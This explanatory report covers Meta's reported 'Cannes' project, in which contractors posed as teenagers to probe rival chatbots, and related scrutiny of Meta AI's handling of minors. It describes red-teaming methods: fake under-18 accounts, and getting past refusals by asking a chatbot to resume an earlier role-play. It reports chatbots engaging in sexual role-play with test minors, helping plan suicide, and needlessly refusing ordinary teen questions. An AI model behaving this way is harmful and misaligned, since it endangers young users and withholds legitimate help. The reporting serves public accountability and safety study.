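# Meta's secret testing of rival chatbots with fake teenage accounts: safety research or competitive intelligence?

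## What did Meta's contractors do, and what is still unknown?

Hundreds of Meta contractors posed as children and teenagers on other companies' chatbots and asked about suicide, sex, drugs and eating disorders, in a project Meta internally called Cannes. WIRED reported on the project at the end of June 2026. Meta called the work ordinary safety testing, while critics saw it as a way to study competitors under the name of child safety. This account relies on other news outlets' summaries of WIRED's article, not the article itself. The fullest summary in English is The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*.

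The contractors tested Character.AI, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Gemini are general assistants that answer questions on almost any subject. Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, many created by other users. Meta's own general assistant, Meta AI, is available in a separate app and inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, according to Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families.

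People have used several terms to describe the project. Safety benchmarking means giving one or more chatbots a fixed set of prompts (the messages a user sends) and scoring how safely they answer. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Competitive intelligence means gathering and analysing information about competitors to guide a company's decisions. A project can be all three at once, because the first two are methods and competitive intelligence is a purpose.

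### When the testing happened

The public learned of Cannes through WIRED's article in June 2026, about ten months after contractors finished one round of testing in August 2025. The project was still active on 21 April 2026, the latest date on which WIRED could establish that it was running. If the work continued without a break between August and April, it lasted at least about eight months. Nobody has given a start date, and the project may have ended the week of 21 April or continued into the summer.

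The dates matter because the chatbots changed in the meantime. The Next Web noted that Character.AI has barred users under 18 from open-ended chat since late 2025. A tester posing as a 14-year-old there would have found a different product in April 2026 than in August 2025. None of the outlets explains whether the testers kept using Character.AI after the change, or what they did there if so.

### How the testing worked

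Covalen, an outsourcing company in Ireland, managed the project for Meta. According to The Journal's November 2025 article *Staff at Irish Meta client firm told 400 jobs at risk*, Covalen had about 2,000 workers in the country and mainly served Meta. Its staff moderated posts on Meta's platforms and trained Meta's AI, and those on the long-term projects then facing cuts worked in a Meta building. So Cannes went to a firm that already did this sort of work for Meta. It is less clear that all the testers were in Ireland.

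The routine itself was simple:

1. A worker set up a test persona, an invented child or teenager, and opened an account with a birth date that made the user younger than 18.
2. From that account the worker sent the chatbot a text prompt or an image. Ticong (2026), in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, lists pills, knives, nooses and medical imagery among the pictures. Some prompts were in French and Spanish, according to 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这些翻车回答，居然是Meta找外包干的* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.
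3. The worker copied the chatbot's reply into a spreadsheet.

WIRED saw one spreadsheet that listed the personas' names, email addresses, passwords and birth dates. The addresses were disposable Gmail and Outlook accounts, and they all had the same password, according to IT之家's *Meta被曝让外包人员伪装未成年人，诱导竞争对手AI聊敏感话题* (2026), another Chinese summary. The shared password suggests that any tester could use any account, though nobody has confirmed this. If testers did share accounts, one tester's conversations could have affected the replies another received, because some chatbots carry details over from one conversation to the next.

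According to IT之家, the project's guidelines called for prompts that would usually draw out replies the chatbots' safety systems should block. ThePrint's *Meta asked workers to pose as minors, discuss drugs and sex* (2026) also describes the aim as getting the chatbot to give an answer it should not give a minor. This is red teaming in the sense above, though it may also have served other purposes. Many prompts were written in the voice of children in crisis, including children who described sexual abuse, violence at school or an illness they were hiding from their parents. Other prompts, according to 爱范儿, read more like jokes.

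### The numbers

The largest figure is for the round that ended in August 2025, in which contractors sent more than 45,000 prompts to the rival chatbots. It is unclear from the summaries whether this figure counts different prompts or every time a prompt was sent. If each prompt went to all three services, the first reading means about 135,000 replies, and the second means about 15,000 different prompts. The load per worker was light either way. Split among, say, 300 people, 45,000 prompts sent would be 150 each.

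The only view of the prompts' contents comes from a much smaller set, a spreadsheet of 3,748 that WIRED read. Hundreds dealt with suicide and self-harm, hundreds more with eating disorders, and at least 239, a little over 6 per cent, with sex or romance. The rest included prompts on drugs, profanity and racial slurs. These shares are not a reliable guide to the whole project, because nothing in the summaries shows how the spreadsheet relates to the August round or whether it is typical. One team may have specialised in self-harm while another handled milder topics.

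Almost nothing is publicly known about how the chatbots answered. ThePrint describes only one outcome, in which a chatbot declined to help a supposed high-school student buy an illegal drug. Google told WIRED that, in its own checks, Gemini had responded in line with its policies. Nobody has published a refusal rate, the share of prompts that a chatbot declines to answer, for any of the three services. Some of the prompts were alarming, but the reporting on Cannes does not establish whether the replies were too.

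### What Meta, Covalen and the workers have said

Meta has not denied the project. A spokesperson told WIRED that checking and comparing chatbots' answers helps keep them safe and age-appropriate, and called this "a responsible, industry-standard practice". The spokesperson added that anyone who suggests otherwise "completely misunderstands how technology companies work to refine and improve their systems". Meta also said that it does not use the results of tests on competitors to train its own models.

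In the statement, the spokesperson defended a general practice, and none of the outlets quotes Meta on fake accounts, personas under 18 or the secrecy. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, disputed the "industry-standard" label for a project of this kind. The closing phrase about companies that "refine and improve their systems" suggests, if anything, that Meta uses the results on its own products. The denial rules out only one such use, training. Ticong also points out that a company can leave rival answers out of its training data and still study them to compare safety behaviour, write its internal rules or check compliance.

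Covalen did not reply to WIRED, but in an internal document it called the work "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking" and described the product as "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance". "Safety benchmarking" matches Meta's own description, and its use in a document not written for the press counts in Meta's favour. "Model comparison" is what a critic would expect to read. But "compliance" could refer to a law, Meta's policies or the terms of a contract, and "comparison" could mean ranking the rivals against each other or against Meta AI. 爱范儿 credits Meta with the wording, but The Next Web and Ticong both attribute the document to Covalen, and a supplier has every reason to call its own output critical. The document is decent evidence of what Covalen thought it was selling, but weaker evidence of Meta's motives.

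The former contractors who spoke to WIRED were uneasy about the work. One said of the material, "I've seen a lot of things I wish I hadn't". Another said that colleagues feared they might be generating or preserving child abuse material, because they were writing sexual prompts in the voices of minors and saving the responses. In 爱范儿's retelling, a worker recalled that everyone they knew on the project was shocked by some of the texts, and that people kept asking one another whether they would get into trouble. Two lawyers who specialise in online speech reviewed examples for WIRED and thought the material did not amount to soliciting child sexual abuse material or to illegal obscenity, but they saw only a selection from tens of thousands of prompts.

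One former contractor suspected that the project was a quiet way to take data from rivals and feed it into Meta's own systems, which Meta denies. But contractors who paste replies into a spreadsheet do not normally see where it goes next, and none of the outlets reports that this one did, so the claim is best read as an honest suspicion.

### How firm the evidence is

WIRED based its report on internal Meta documents and five people with knowledge of the project, according to IT之家 and *Meta内部项目曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary that 凤凰网科技 published the day the story broke. The most specific facts come from the documents: the list of personas, the 3,748 prompts and their subjects, the guidelines on how to word them, and Covalen's description of the work. These facts are the hardest parts of the story to dispute, and Meta has not disputed them.

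The basis for other facts is harder to trace. The summaries attribute the headcount of "hundreds" to the documents and the five people together. They present the figure of 45,000 and the date of 21 April as WIRED's findings, without distinguishing documents from testimony. All three are plausible, but their repetition in several outlets adds no independent support because every outlet drew on the same article.

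The only evidence of the workers' fears comes from interviews, and relations between Covalen and its staff were bad at the time. RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin* reported in May 2026 that about 300 people had lost their jobs in redundancies that began in November 2025, and that the company had announced around 720 more potential cuts in April. Nobody has shown that WIRED's sources were among those affected. Even if they were, a grievance wouldn't make them wrong about how the job felt, though it would be another reason to take the numbers from the spreadsheets rather than from their memory.

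The other details come only from the companies. Meta says it does not train on the results, but no outsider has been able to check this. The rivals say they had not authorised the testing, though Meta has not contradicted them.

### What nobody has disclosed

Very little has come out since. OpenAI said at the time that it was looking into the matter, but no result seems to have become public. IT之家 was still retelling the original findings on 6 July 2026, and no new document or named witness on Cannes appears to have surfaced between then and early December. The nearest thing to a follow-up came in September. *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026) covered Meta's plan to rely more on AI to police harmful material, and a former Meta AI trainer's case for keeping human reviewers.

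Important facts are still unknown, starting with who at Meta ordered the work. No outlet names a person, a team or a budget. Who ordered it may be the most useful missing fact, because a request from the people responsible for teenagers' safety on Meta AI would suggest a very different purpose from a request by people planning how to beat ChatGPT.

No one has described how Meta or Covalen scored the answers. Copying replies into a spreadsheet becomes benchmarking only when someone applies a scoring rule to them. When a child writes about suicide, a flat refusal may be worse than a reply that declines the dangerous part and gives the number of a crisis line. A scheme that counts refusals could therefore rank the three chatbots differently from one that rewards good referrals. A scoring guide with categories such as refusals and referrals would strongly support Meta's description of the project.

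It is unclear whether Meta AI got the same prompts, but Meta did test its own systems on similar subjects. In July 2025, a month before the big Cannes round ended, The Journal found that Covalen workers were posing as suicidal people and as paedophiles to train Llama, Meta's family of AI models, not to respond to such requests. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* summarises court evidence from New Mexico that includes results from Meta's internal tests of its own chatbots. Meta has also written that, before releasing Muse Spark, a model it built to run Meta AI, it checked the model against its child safety policies. Meta could easily have put the Cannes prompts to Meta AI as well, and Covalen's talk of "model comparison" makes it reasonable to guess that it did, but nothing public connects any of these tests to the Cannes spreadsheets.

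The last unknown is what Meta did with the tens of thousands of chatbot replies collected in spreadsheets. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* states that the documents WIRED reviewed don't show this, and ThePrint found no answer in WIRED's article either. Meta has ruled out using the replies for training, but it has not said who read them, whether they led to any changes in Meta AI, or whether it still has them.

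## What scrutiny did Meta face over teenagers using Meta AI?

Between April and September 2025, around the time that contractors were testing rival chatbots for Meta, journalists, a non-profit and a federal agency looked into how Meta's own chatbots treated teenagers. Some of them also used fake teenage accounts. The inquiries covered Meta AI, the company's assistant, and AI characters, which are chatbots on Meta's apps that play personas created by Meta or by users. Meta eventually stopped teenagers from using the characters but still let them use the assistant.

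### The Wall Street Journal's tests

Wall Street Journal reporters ran the first big test after hearing that Meta's own staff were worried. They held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and the AI characters, starting in January, for *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), published in April. They used some Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and in some conversations the tester began by giving an age and school grade.

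Both kinds of chatbot took part in sexual role-play with under-age test users. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. The newspaper compared its tactics to red teaming, and Meta had already found the same weakness through red teaming of its own. An employee had written in an internal note that Meta AI would break its rules within a few prompts even if the user claimed to be 13.

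A Meta spokesman called the chatbot use in the reporters' tests "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and said Meta had taken extra measures against people who want to "spend hours manipulating our products into extreme use cases". Fortune (2025) pointed out that Meta did not deny that its chatbots behaved this way. Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02 per cent of AI responses to under-18s over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

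That number is less reassuring than it looks because it is a share of all responses, including homework help and small talk, so it doesn't show how many teenagers had a sexual conversation. If Meta's chatbots sent teenagers 10 million responses in those 30 days, 2,000 of them would have been sexual. The count also depends on how well Meta can detect sexual content, and the reporters had just got around its filters.

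By August 2025 Meta was paying for staged conversations for Cannes, similar to those its spokesman had called manufactured in April. This is in tension with his reply, though a company can think a failure is rare and still worth looking for. But if staged conversations are poor evidence about ordinary teenagers on Meta AI, the same is true of the 45,000 Cannes prompts as evidence about teenagers on ChatGPT.

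In response to the newspaper's findings, Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from having sexual role-play with Meta AI and sharply limited explicit audio in licensed celebrity voices. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already agreed to bar registered teen accounts from user-made characters, after a long campaign by safety-minded staff. But in the last days before publication, Meta AI still often allowed romantic role-play with users who said they were underage. In May the South Carolina Attorney General's office (2025) raised the newspaper's findings in a letter to Meta.

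### The rules that Reuters made public

In August 2025 attention moved from how the chatbots behaved to what Meta's rules allowed. Jeff Horwitz of the news agency Reuters reported on an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which classed possible chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Under these rules a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to the version of the story Global News carried.

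The rules did prohibit chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* explains that the 200-page document set the limits of what Meta would tolerate, so an "acceptable" answer was not necessarily one Meta wanted.

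The document shows that the explicit conversations in the newspaper's tests broke Meta's rules, but the romantic talk that led up to them did not. Better filters could prevent the explicit conversations, but Meta had to change its policy to prevent the romantic talk.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent questions that month, but before the article was published. It also said the document did not fit its broader policies, which is hard to reconcile with the list of people who approved it. Senator Markey's office instead argued in a letter that Meta left the rules in place until the Reuters report exposed them. On either account, the rules still allowed romantic talk more than three months after the April tests.

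The document is also relevant to Cannes, whose scoring guide is missing. Until August 2025, Meta had a list of acceptable and unacceptable answers that allowed some romantic replies to children. There is no public evidence that the people running Cannes used it. If they did, a rival chatbot could have scored well for an answer that most parents would find appalling.

### Common Sense Media's assessment

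On 28 August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters report, Common Sense Media published an assessment of Meta AI. The next month, Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media's head of AI programmes, told a US Senate subcommittee that the organisation had worked with a Stanford Medicine laboratory for mental health innovation and tested chatbots from accounts modelled on teenagers (Torney, 2025, *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*). His examples came from accounts with a stated age of 14. The tests covered self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, dangerous advice and mental health crises.

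The worst results concerned suicide and self-harm. Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations where a tester's prompts clearly contained such material. In some conversations, it joined the supposed teenager in planning a suicide. It also gave dieting advice to accounts that showed obvious signs of an eating disorder.

Common Sense Media also found that Meta AI sometimes refused to answer teenagers' ordinary questions about friendship or growing up, but continued conversations about drugs or extreme dieting. Its memory feature, which stores details about a user for later conversations, saved one tester's weight goals but not that she loved her sister and liked history class. The assessment found that filtering of sexual content for teen accounts had improved greatly since the earlier scandal, though explicit role-play still got through at times.

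As the outlets describe it, Cannes tested single prompts and replies, which would not reveal several of these problems, such as a chatbot giving in on the fifth request or bringing up a dangerous diet the following week. Meta would have needed longer conversations to learn whether ChatGPT and Gemini shared Meta AI's worst faults.

The two projects covered many of the same subjects, but that doesn't mean either copied the other. Common Sense Media used a standard test plan, and anyone worried about teenagers and chatbots would probably choose similar subjects.

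The claim that Meta AI often failed in a crisis looks solid, but the exact rate is much less certain. Torney told the senators that The Washington Post had reviewed the tests and independently corroborated many of the results. His team could still get harmful replies on 12 September, after Meta had said it had fixed the problems. However, the "about one in five" rate comes without a published number of conversations, and Common Sense Media campaigns on these issues and launched a petition against Meta's AI companions alongside the results.

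Torney also said that his organisation shared its findings with Meta two business days before publication, and that only the company's crisis communications team got in touch. At other AI companies, he said, the people responsible for product safety usually reply. This is one side's account of one exchange, and Meta's product staff may have read the findings without replying. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that Meta was eager to learn from safety tests.

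### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. The seven included Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI. Every company whose chatbot the Cannes contractors tested therefore got the same order. The FTC (2025) announced the inquiry under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose.

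The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to answer under oath. Among other things, the agency wanted to know:

- how the company trained, tested and red-teamed its companion chatbots before release, and whether it did so differently for different age groups;
- which safeguards it considered or tested, and why it rejected any that it did not adopt;
- how it decided whether to allow sexual conversations, including with minors;
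- which features of its characters it designed in order to compete with other providers;
- who carried out the safety assessments, with what qualifications, and whether they worked for the company or for a third party.

These questions are about each company's own products, so answering them would not necessarily reveal Cannes. An answer to the second could, if Meta used what it learned from rivals to choose safeguards for Meta AI. The order cannot explain the big August round, because the commissioners approved the inquiry on 10 September. It could be one reason the project was still active the following April and Covalen's document mentioned "compliance", but there is no direct evidence for either link.

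The study is unfinished. In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the legal news service MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating, that data was already arriving and that he expected to publish in 2027. He said such studies usually take about five years and that he wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement cases. The FTC will report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so the published study may not show whether Meta mentioned Cannes. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, from September 2026, describes a separate inquiry.

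### The New Mexico evidence

A lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, provided the most detailed look inside Meta. His office obtained internal messages and documents, some of which became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that they show Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. In one exchange, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off.

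Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the state's portrayal inaccurate and said it relied on selective information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. The state is suing Meta and chose which excerpts to present, and a few messages between employees are weak evidence of what the chief executive thought. The messages are better evidence that Meta's staff disagreed about how much to protect teenagers, and that the more cautious employees lost at least some of the arguments.

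At the trial in February 2026, Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness, cited results from Meta's own tests. In those tests, Meta's chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67 per cent of the time, according to NYU Tandon.

Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) ties the results to a product that Meta had not released and to one kind of harm, the exploitation of children. The 67 per cent is most likely the failure rate for that category, and probably not for the Meta AI that teenagers were using. Since the figure is given as "up to" 67 per cent, failure rates in other categories were no higher and may have been much lower.

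The percentage is how often the chatbot broke Meta's own content policies under test. NYU Tandon doesn't give the number of prompts or their wording. If these were red-teaming prompts, meant to provoke violations, the figure doesn't mean that two in three ordinary conversations go wrong. If Meta held the product back because of the results, they would count in favour of its testing. Stone's criticism that the state used documents selectively came before the trial and concerned the January filing, so it doesn't settle what the test results mean.

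The 67 per cent figure is also one of the better arguments for testing competitors, because a product team can learn little from it alone about how hard the problem is. If ChatGPT failed 10 per cent of the same prompts, Meta would know that a much safer chatbot was possible, whereas a 60 per cent failure rate might mean that the prompts were very hard or that the whole industry handled them badly. Meta could have made that comparison through Cannes, but no public document shows that it did.

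The jury found against Meta in March 2026, counting 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and ordering the company to pay $375 million, as Fortune (2026) reported. The case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram rather than chatbots. The state said adults could reach children on those platforms and obtain sexual images from them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). In August 2026, Meta also reached a settlement with 52 state and local attorneys general, capped at about $16.7 billion. Techdirt's *Meta Just Paid Nearly $17 Billion* (2026) describes it as the end of cases over child safety on Meta's platforms. Both sums reflect how expensive child safety had become for Meta in general, and neither should be attributed to what Meta AI told teenagers.

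### What Meta changed for teenagers

After the fixes of April and August 2025, Meta announced broader protections. In mid-October it said that the limits it was introducing for teenagers on Instagram, modelled on PG-13 films, would also apply to AI chats. Three days later it promised parental controls for early 2026. Ortutay (2025) reported in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* that parents would be able to turn off private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and get a general idea of what their children discussed, but would not be able to turn off Meta AI. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thought that Meta's announcements that week were meant to reassure parents and head off legislation.

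In January 2026, Meta blocked teenagers from its AI characters but let them keep using the assistant. The block was worldwide and covered accounts with a teenager's birth date as well as users whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters*. Meta called it a temporary step while it rebuilt the characters with parental controls. It was the most drastic of the changes, and it came as the New Mexico documents were becoming public, weeks before a trial.

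From April 2026, parents could see the topics of their children's AI queries inside Meta's other apps. In July, about two weeks after WIRED's report on Cannes, Meta announced alerts for parents whose child discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI. Such a system takes longer than two weeks to plan, so Cannes probably did not prompt it. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* also mentions a plan to alert first responders when someone seems to be in immediate danger, and reports that more than 75 clinicians gave feedback on how Meta AI should respond. Constantin's *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI* (2026) places the alerts in the context of growing scrutiny of how chatbots treat young users. The alerts were due by the end of the year in Ireland, where Covalen is based, according to The Irish Times' *Meta to alert parents if teens ask AI chat bots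 about suicide* (2026).

In the newest change, on 5 October 2026, Meta extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app. According to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026), parents who turn it on can see the topics their child asked about over the past seven days, but not the conversations. They can also switch the child from the default setting for users aged 13 and over to a stricter one. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the tools as global.

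Meta has made real but partial progress on what Common Sense Media asked for in August 2025. The organisation had complained that parents could neither monitor nor block these conversations, and parents can now do some of both. It had also told Meta to remove everyone under 18 from Meta AI until the company had rebuilt its safety systems, but Meta did this only for the characters. Most of the newer tools help only teenagers whose parents have switched on supervision. Torney's retest of September 2025 is too old to show how well Meta AI now answers a teenager in crisis.

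### Why Meta might have wanted to test its rivals

By the summer of 2025 Meta had an obvious reason to find out how other companies protected teenagers. Reporters had got past its filters, and its own staff had warned of the same weakness. The Wall Street Journal had also noted that the free versions of Gemini and OpenAI's chatbot seemed stricter than Meta about romantic role-play with characters of high-school age. Anyone told to fix Meta AI would want to see how Gemini replied to a 14-year-old who mentioned suicide. Meta's later work with clinicians shows that it did put effort into such answers, though getting advice from clinicians is different from collecting competitors' replies in a spreadsheet.

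Meta had an equally good reason to want proof that its rivals were no better, because much of the criticism compared it with them. The newspaper called Meta "unique among its top peers" in offering romantic role-play, and Torney told the Senate that Meta was particularly bad compared with other leading AI companies. A company can answer such criticism only with evidence about the others, whether for a court, a regulator or its own executives. Meta has published no such comparison, which is mild evidence against a public relations campaign, but it may have wanted the evidence for private use.

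An older episode suggests a third possibility, that comparing its chatbots' safety with competitors' could lead Meta to loosen its own rules. At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to manipulate than its rivals', but also duller. According to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious, and Meta loosened its rules, including those on romantic role-play. Meta denies that he resisted safeguards. If the account is right, it's a good reason not to assume that Meta would use safety data only to improve safety, although loosening the rules would be much harder now, because every change since April 2025 has tightened them.

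The timing does little to show whether Cannes was a response to this scrutiny. The August 2025 round ended in the same month as the Reuters report and Common Sense Media's assessment, but writing guidelines, setting up accounts and preparing prompts in several languages all take time, and Reuters put its questions to Meta only that month. If a scandal did prompt the project, the April tests are more likely to have been the cause than anything in August. Covalen's workers were also already doing similar role-play to train Meta's own models in July, so Cannes may have extended that work to other companies' chatbots.

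No source shows that any of these events caused the project. Meta was criticized over teenagers and chatbots for most of the time between April 2025 and the summer of 2026, so a testing project would have coincided with some scandal almost whenever it ran. A dated request for the work would be stronger evidence than this overlap, because it would show whether the request came before or after the newspaper approached Meta with its findings.

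## How did commentators describe the project in June and July 2026?

Most commentary on Cannes was critical. Some commentators disliked the fake accounts and the secrecy, and others suspected Meta's motives. A few thought the tests might help teenagers. The coverage quotes only one outside expert on AI testing, Rumman Chowdhury.

### Rumman Chowdhury's criticism

Chowdhury, the founder of Humane Intelligence, read a sample of the prompts and a summary of the work before commenting to WIRED, according to Ticong. She made one claim about Meta's method and another about what the word "safety" can hide.

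The Next Web quotes her as saying that a long project run through "dummy accounts masquerading as children" is "outside what is usually described as 'industry standard' evaluation". This is a direct reply to Meta's defence. Anyone could check her claim by comparing Cannes with other companies' tests, without knowing why Meta ran the project.

Chowdhury did not object to comparing chatbots as such. According to 爱范儿, she accepted that data for comparing models is useful, but said Cannes was different because of its scale, its opacity and its concealment from the tested companies. *Meta遭爆秘密測試競爭對手AI* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, adds her point that Meta neither published the results nor shared them with other companies, so outsiders can't easily judge what the project contributed to safety research. The English-language summaries leave this out, though it bears on who could have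 benefited. If the tests showed ChatGPT mishandling a suicidal teenager, OpenAI could have fixed the problem only if someone had told it.

Chowdhury also claimed that the project sat in a "governance gray zone where safety becomes a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices". Anticompetitive practices damage competition itself, as when companies fix prices or a dominant one shuts others out, whereas studying a rival's product to build a better one is a way of competing. None of the outlets reports which practice she had in mind, and nothing known about Cannes obviously fits. "Gray zone" also suggests that the rules are unclear, not that Meta broke them, so her remark is better read as a warning about what unclear rules allow than as a finding about Meta. 爱范儿 dropped that caution and presented Cannes as a typical case of safety serving as a fig leaf.

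Her view of the method deserves more weight than her view of the motive. Evaluation is her field, and she could judge how unusual the test was from a sample of prompts and a summary. She could not have learned from that material who at Meta read the answers or why they wanted them.

### Commentators who saw a possible benefit

The Decoder came closest to accepting Meta's account. It wrote that concern about teenagers and chatbots "likely drove" the testing. To show the scale of the problem, it cited a report by the UK organisation Internet Matters, which found that 64 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots. Among those aged 9 to 12, 58 per cent said they used them, despite a minimum age of 13. The Decoder also listed deaths that families or reporters had linked to chatbots, although one of the three people it described was 23.

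These facts would give any chatbot company a reason to test, but they don't show why Meta did. The Decoder cites no Meta document or employee for the motive. "Concern" is also ambiguous, since a company could be worried about teenagers or about lawsuits over teenagers and would run much the same tests either way.

Ticong was more specific about how the project could help, saying the replies might show Meta when other chatbots refuse, when they direct a young person to sources of help and when their safeguards fail. Better answers in Meta's apps could reach a great many young people. But Ticong did not think a possible benefit excused the fake minor accounts, the secrecy or prompts written to draw out risky answers. Ticong concluded that for a company trying to prove its own AI safe for young users, how it ran the test might matter as much as what it learned.

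The benefit is real only if Meta acted on the answers, and nobody has shown that it did. The objections to the fake ages and difficult prompts are weaker than the objection to secrecy. A tester has to pose as a 14-year-old to learn how a chatbot treats one, and a test without difficult prompts would reveal little. Advance notice might have spoiled the test, since a company could have adjusted its chatbot beforehand, but Meta could have told the companies afterwards.

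*21 Zuck Street*, an essay in the anonymous Substack newsletter exploringchatgpt, defended part of the method on similar grounds. It argued that using adults who pose as teenagers may be safer than using real teenagers, because no child has to see a dangerous reply. The writer still saw possible harm to the contractors, who had to read and write the material, and a risk in the stored replies.

The essay's main objection was that a rival had done the testing. The writer argued that a university wants evidence, a regulator wants compliance and a rival wants advantage. These motives can overlap, and the writer accepted that Meta had asked the chatbots real safety questions. But the writer considered Meta badly placed to act as a watchdog, and also mentioned that the Texas attorney general had investigated Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that might lead children to think they were getting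 mental-health care.

That is a good reason for caution, though a chatbot's bad answer is just as bad when a competitor finds it, as the essay more or less concedes. But a competitor can choose which results anyone else sees. Meta could have publicised a test in which Gemini did badly and kept quiet about one in which Meta AI did worse. Independent testers have biases too, but they don't usually sell one of the products being tested. The essay's subtitle calls Cannes a "sting operation", which doesn't quite fit, because a sting is meant to expose somebody and Meta didn't do that.

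Nor did the writer want to stop companies from testing each other's chatbots. The essay calls for public rules, including:

- safe harbours, which are promises not to punish or sue researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules;
- clearer norms for disclosing results;
- limits on fake identities, and rules for scenarios involving minors;
- a sharper distinction between checking a chatbot's safety and harvesting its answers.

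### Commentators who suspected Meta's motives

The Next Web presented the story as a choice. Either Meta was making chatbots safer, or it had sent contractors posing as children to mine its rivals for information and then presented this as a safety exercise. The article's closing passage was headed "Both readings cannot be true". But in the paragraph just before that heading, The Next Web wrote that safety testing and competitive intelligence "can start to blur", which is hard to reconcile with a strict choice.

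The Next Web's reasons for suspicion were more careful than its article's ending. It accepted that companies compare their products with rivals' and gave an earlier example involving Google, but it found the scale, disguise and subject matter of Cannes unusual. It also expected that Meta would have to convince regulators of its version, though none of the June and July coverage reports that a regulator had asked about the project.

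爱范儿 went further and asked whether Meta, unable to build a good model of its own, was probing other companies' models to discredit them. It called AI safety Meta's handiest weapon in a commercial war. It argued that a company that can prove a rival's chatbot fails more easily than its own gains leverage with the public, with regulators and in business negotiations. It added that the leading models now have similar benchmark scores, so people's accounts of what a chatbot told them are more persuasive and spread more easily.

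This motive makes sense, and exploringchatgpt also thought companies could use such results in lobbying and lawsuits. But Meta has published no comparison with its rivals, and on the public evidence, 爱范儿's suspicion is a guess about what Meta could have done.

The same article makes a less dramatic but more convincing argument that the public has no good way to know which chatbot is safe if companies test safety themselves, interpret the results themselves and use them against each other. 爱范儿 also saw the use of an outsourcing firm as a familiar arrangement in which the client talks about safety, the contractors bear the strain, and everyone involved can claim responsibility for only a small part.

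Other outlets conveyed a view mostly through emphasis. *未經授權的「安全測試」？* (2026), from the Taiwanese site TechNews, put "safety test" in quotation marks in its headline and asked whether the test was unauthorised. *Meta najela ljudi, ki so se pretvarjali, da so otroci*, from the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, distinguished using a competitor's model, which is common, from testing its safeguards, which is less so. The longer articles mostly missed this distinction. ThePrint opened with the global race to build better AI and then described the aim as testing safety systems, without judging between the two ideas. Like 凤凰网科技, it reported Meta's defence and quoted no outside critic.

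### Who is missing from the debate

None of these outlets quotes an outside defender of Meta. Only Meta's spokesperson fully defended the project, and independent support was at most partial. exploringchatgpt agreed that AI companies test one another all the time, and the two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED addressed only whether the material was illegal.

Lawmakers, child-safety groups and well-known technology columnists are also absent from the coverage of Cannes. Neither Senator Markey's office nor Common Sense Media appears, though both criticised Meta over its own chatbots in 2025. One possible reason is that no real child took part, and the most obvious injured parties were three other technology companies. Another is that most outlets wrote short summaries and did no interviews of their own. Someone may well have defended or attacked the project on social media or in a newsletter,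 so the lack of comment in these articles doesn't show that experts agreed.

### What the commentary is worth as evidence

Nearly all of the commentary rests on WIRED's report. The Next Web, eWeek, 爱范儿 and ETtoday carry Chowdhury's remarks, but they are repeating what she told WIRED. exploringchatgpt relied on secondary coverage, citing The Next Web, eWeek and The Decoder for the facts of the project, but not WIRED.

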